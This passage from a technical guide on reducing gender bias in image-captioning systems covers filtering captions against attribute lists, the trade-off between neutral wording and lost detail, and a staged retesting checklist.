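A script can compare the language model's sentence with the attribute list to check that the model added nothing. If the list contains grey hair, smiling, eyeglasses and earrings, and the model writes "An elegant woman with silver hair smiles warmly behind her glasses," the script should flag "elegant", "woman", "her" and "warmly", and report that the earrings are missing. A short table of approved synonyms allows "silver". If the sentence fails, the pipeline can use a template instead, producing "A person with grey hair, glasses and earrings, smiling."

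A developer can keep some of the benefits of rewriting by letting the language model change the word order and choose among approved synonyms. Counting the rejected words for each group is also useful because it shows which opinions the model would have added about that group.

Besides the records an auditor would request, the developer should note the reason for each change, the person responsible, and a sample of captions from before and after. Otherwise, a later developer may restore the "Attractive" attribute because it raises a retrieval score, without knowing why someone removed it.

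### When neutral wording removes too much

A captioning system can pass most tests for gender bias by calling everyone "a person". *BioPro* objects to this kind of uniform treatment, citing research in which instructions to avoid bias made language models worse at recognising when a difference between groups matters. The objection applies to captions too, because neutral wording can leave out details that blind readers want. It can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If a photo library's captions never say "women", a search for women engineers may find none.

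Part of the answer is in the exceptions to the sample specification. If a news story is about the first spacewalk by two women, the caption for its photograph should say "two women", because the article is a source for their gender. A system given only the picture will write "two astronauts" and leave out what made the spacewalk news. Giving the captioning model the surrounding text may therefore help readers more than any change to its internal calculations.

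Where there is no source, neutral wording should replace only the guess. In one BioPro example, the original caption described a young man in a blue shirt and red hat riding a skateboard. The new caption changed "young man" to "person" and kept the shirt, hat and skateboard. That is a small loss of detail, but shortening the caption to "a person on a ramp" would be a serious one. An auditor can check for such losses by counting the visible details in each caption before and after the change, separately for each group.

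This doesn't fully settle the disagreement. BioPro treats gender as visible in a clear picture, while the specification holds that only the person or a reliable source can state it. Readers who want the most likely answer will prefer BioPro's approach, but someone whom the system would misgender has good reason to prefer the specification's. A product can reduce the conflict by keeping the default caption gender-neutral and answering a follow-up question by describing the visible cues and saying plainly that they don't establish gender.

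### What to test again after a change

The developer should save the old captions, test on images that were not used to choose the remedy, and start with the tests that take the least work. If a test fails, the developer should fix the fault and rerun the tests from the beginning, because the fix is another change that needs checking.

1. **Basic function.** Ask simple questions about the objects in the pictures, read a sample of captions for garbled text, and search for the faults that fail a release.
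2. **Clear pictures.** Count right, wrong and neutral gender words for women and men separately, then repeat the counts for common objects, since an average can hide a worse result for umbrellas or baseball.
3. **Unclear pictures.** Count every gender word as a guess. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) offers a model for this test: generated pictures of faceless figures in 15 occupations, from which a person removed any with visible gender cues. Its open-ended prompt asks only what the person is doing, so any gender word comes from the model.
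4. **The other words.** Repeat the leakage test and the paired-picture test, and count opinions such as "elegant" and "confident" by group.
5. **Groups the change didn't target.** Repeat the checks for skin tone, age and disability, because most of these remedies were built and tested for gender alone.
6. **Readers.** Have blind readers compare old and new captions without knowing which is which, and ask what they could no longer find out.
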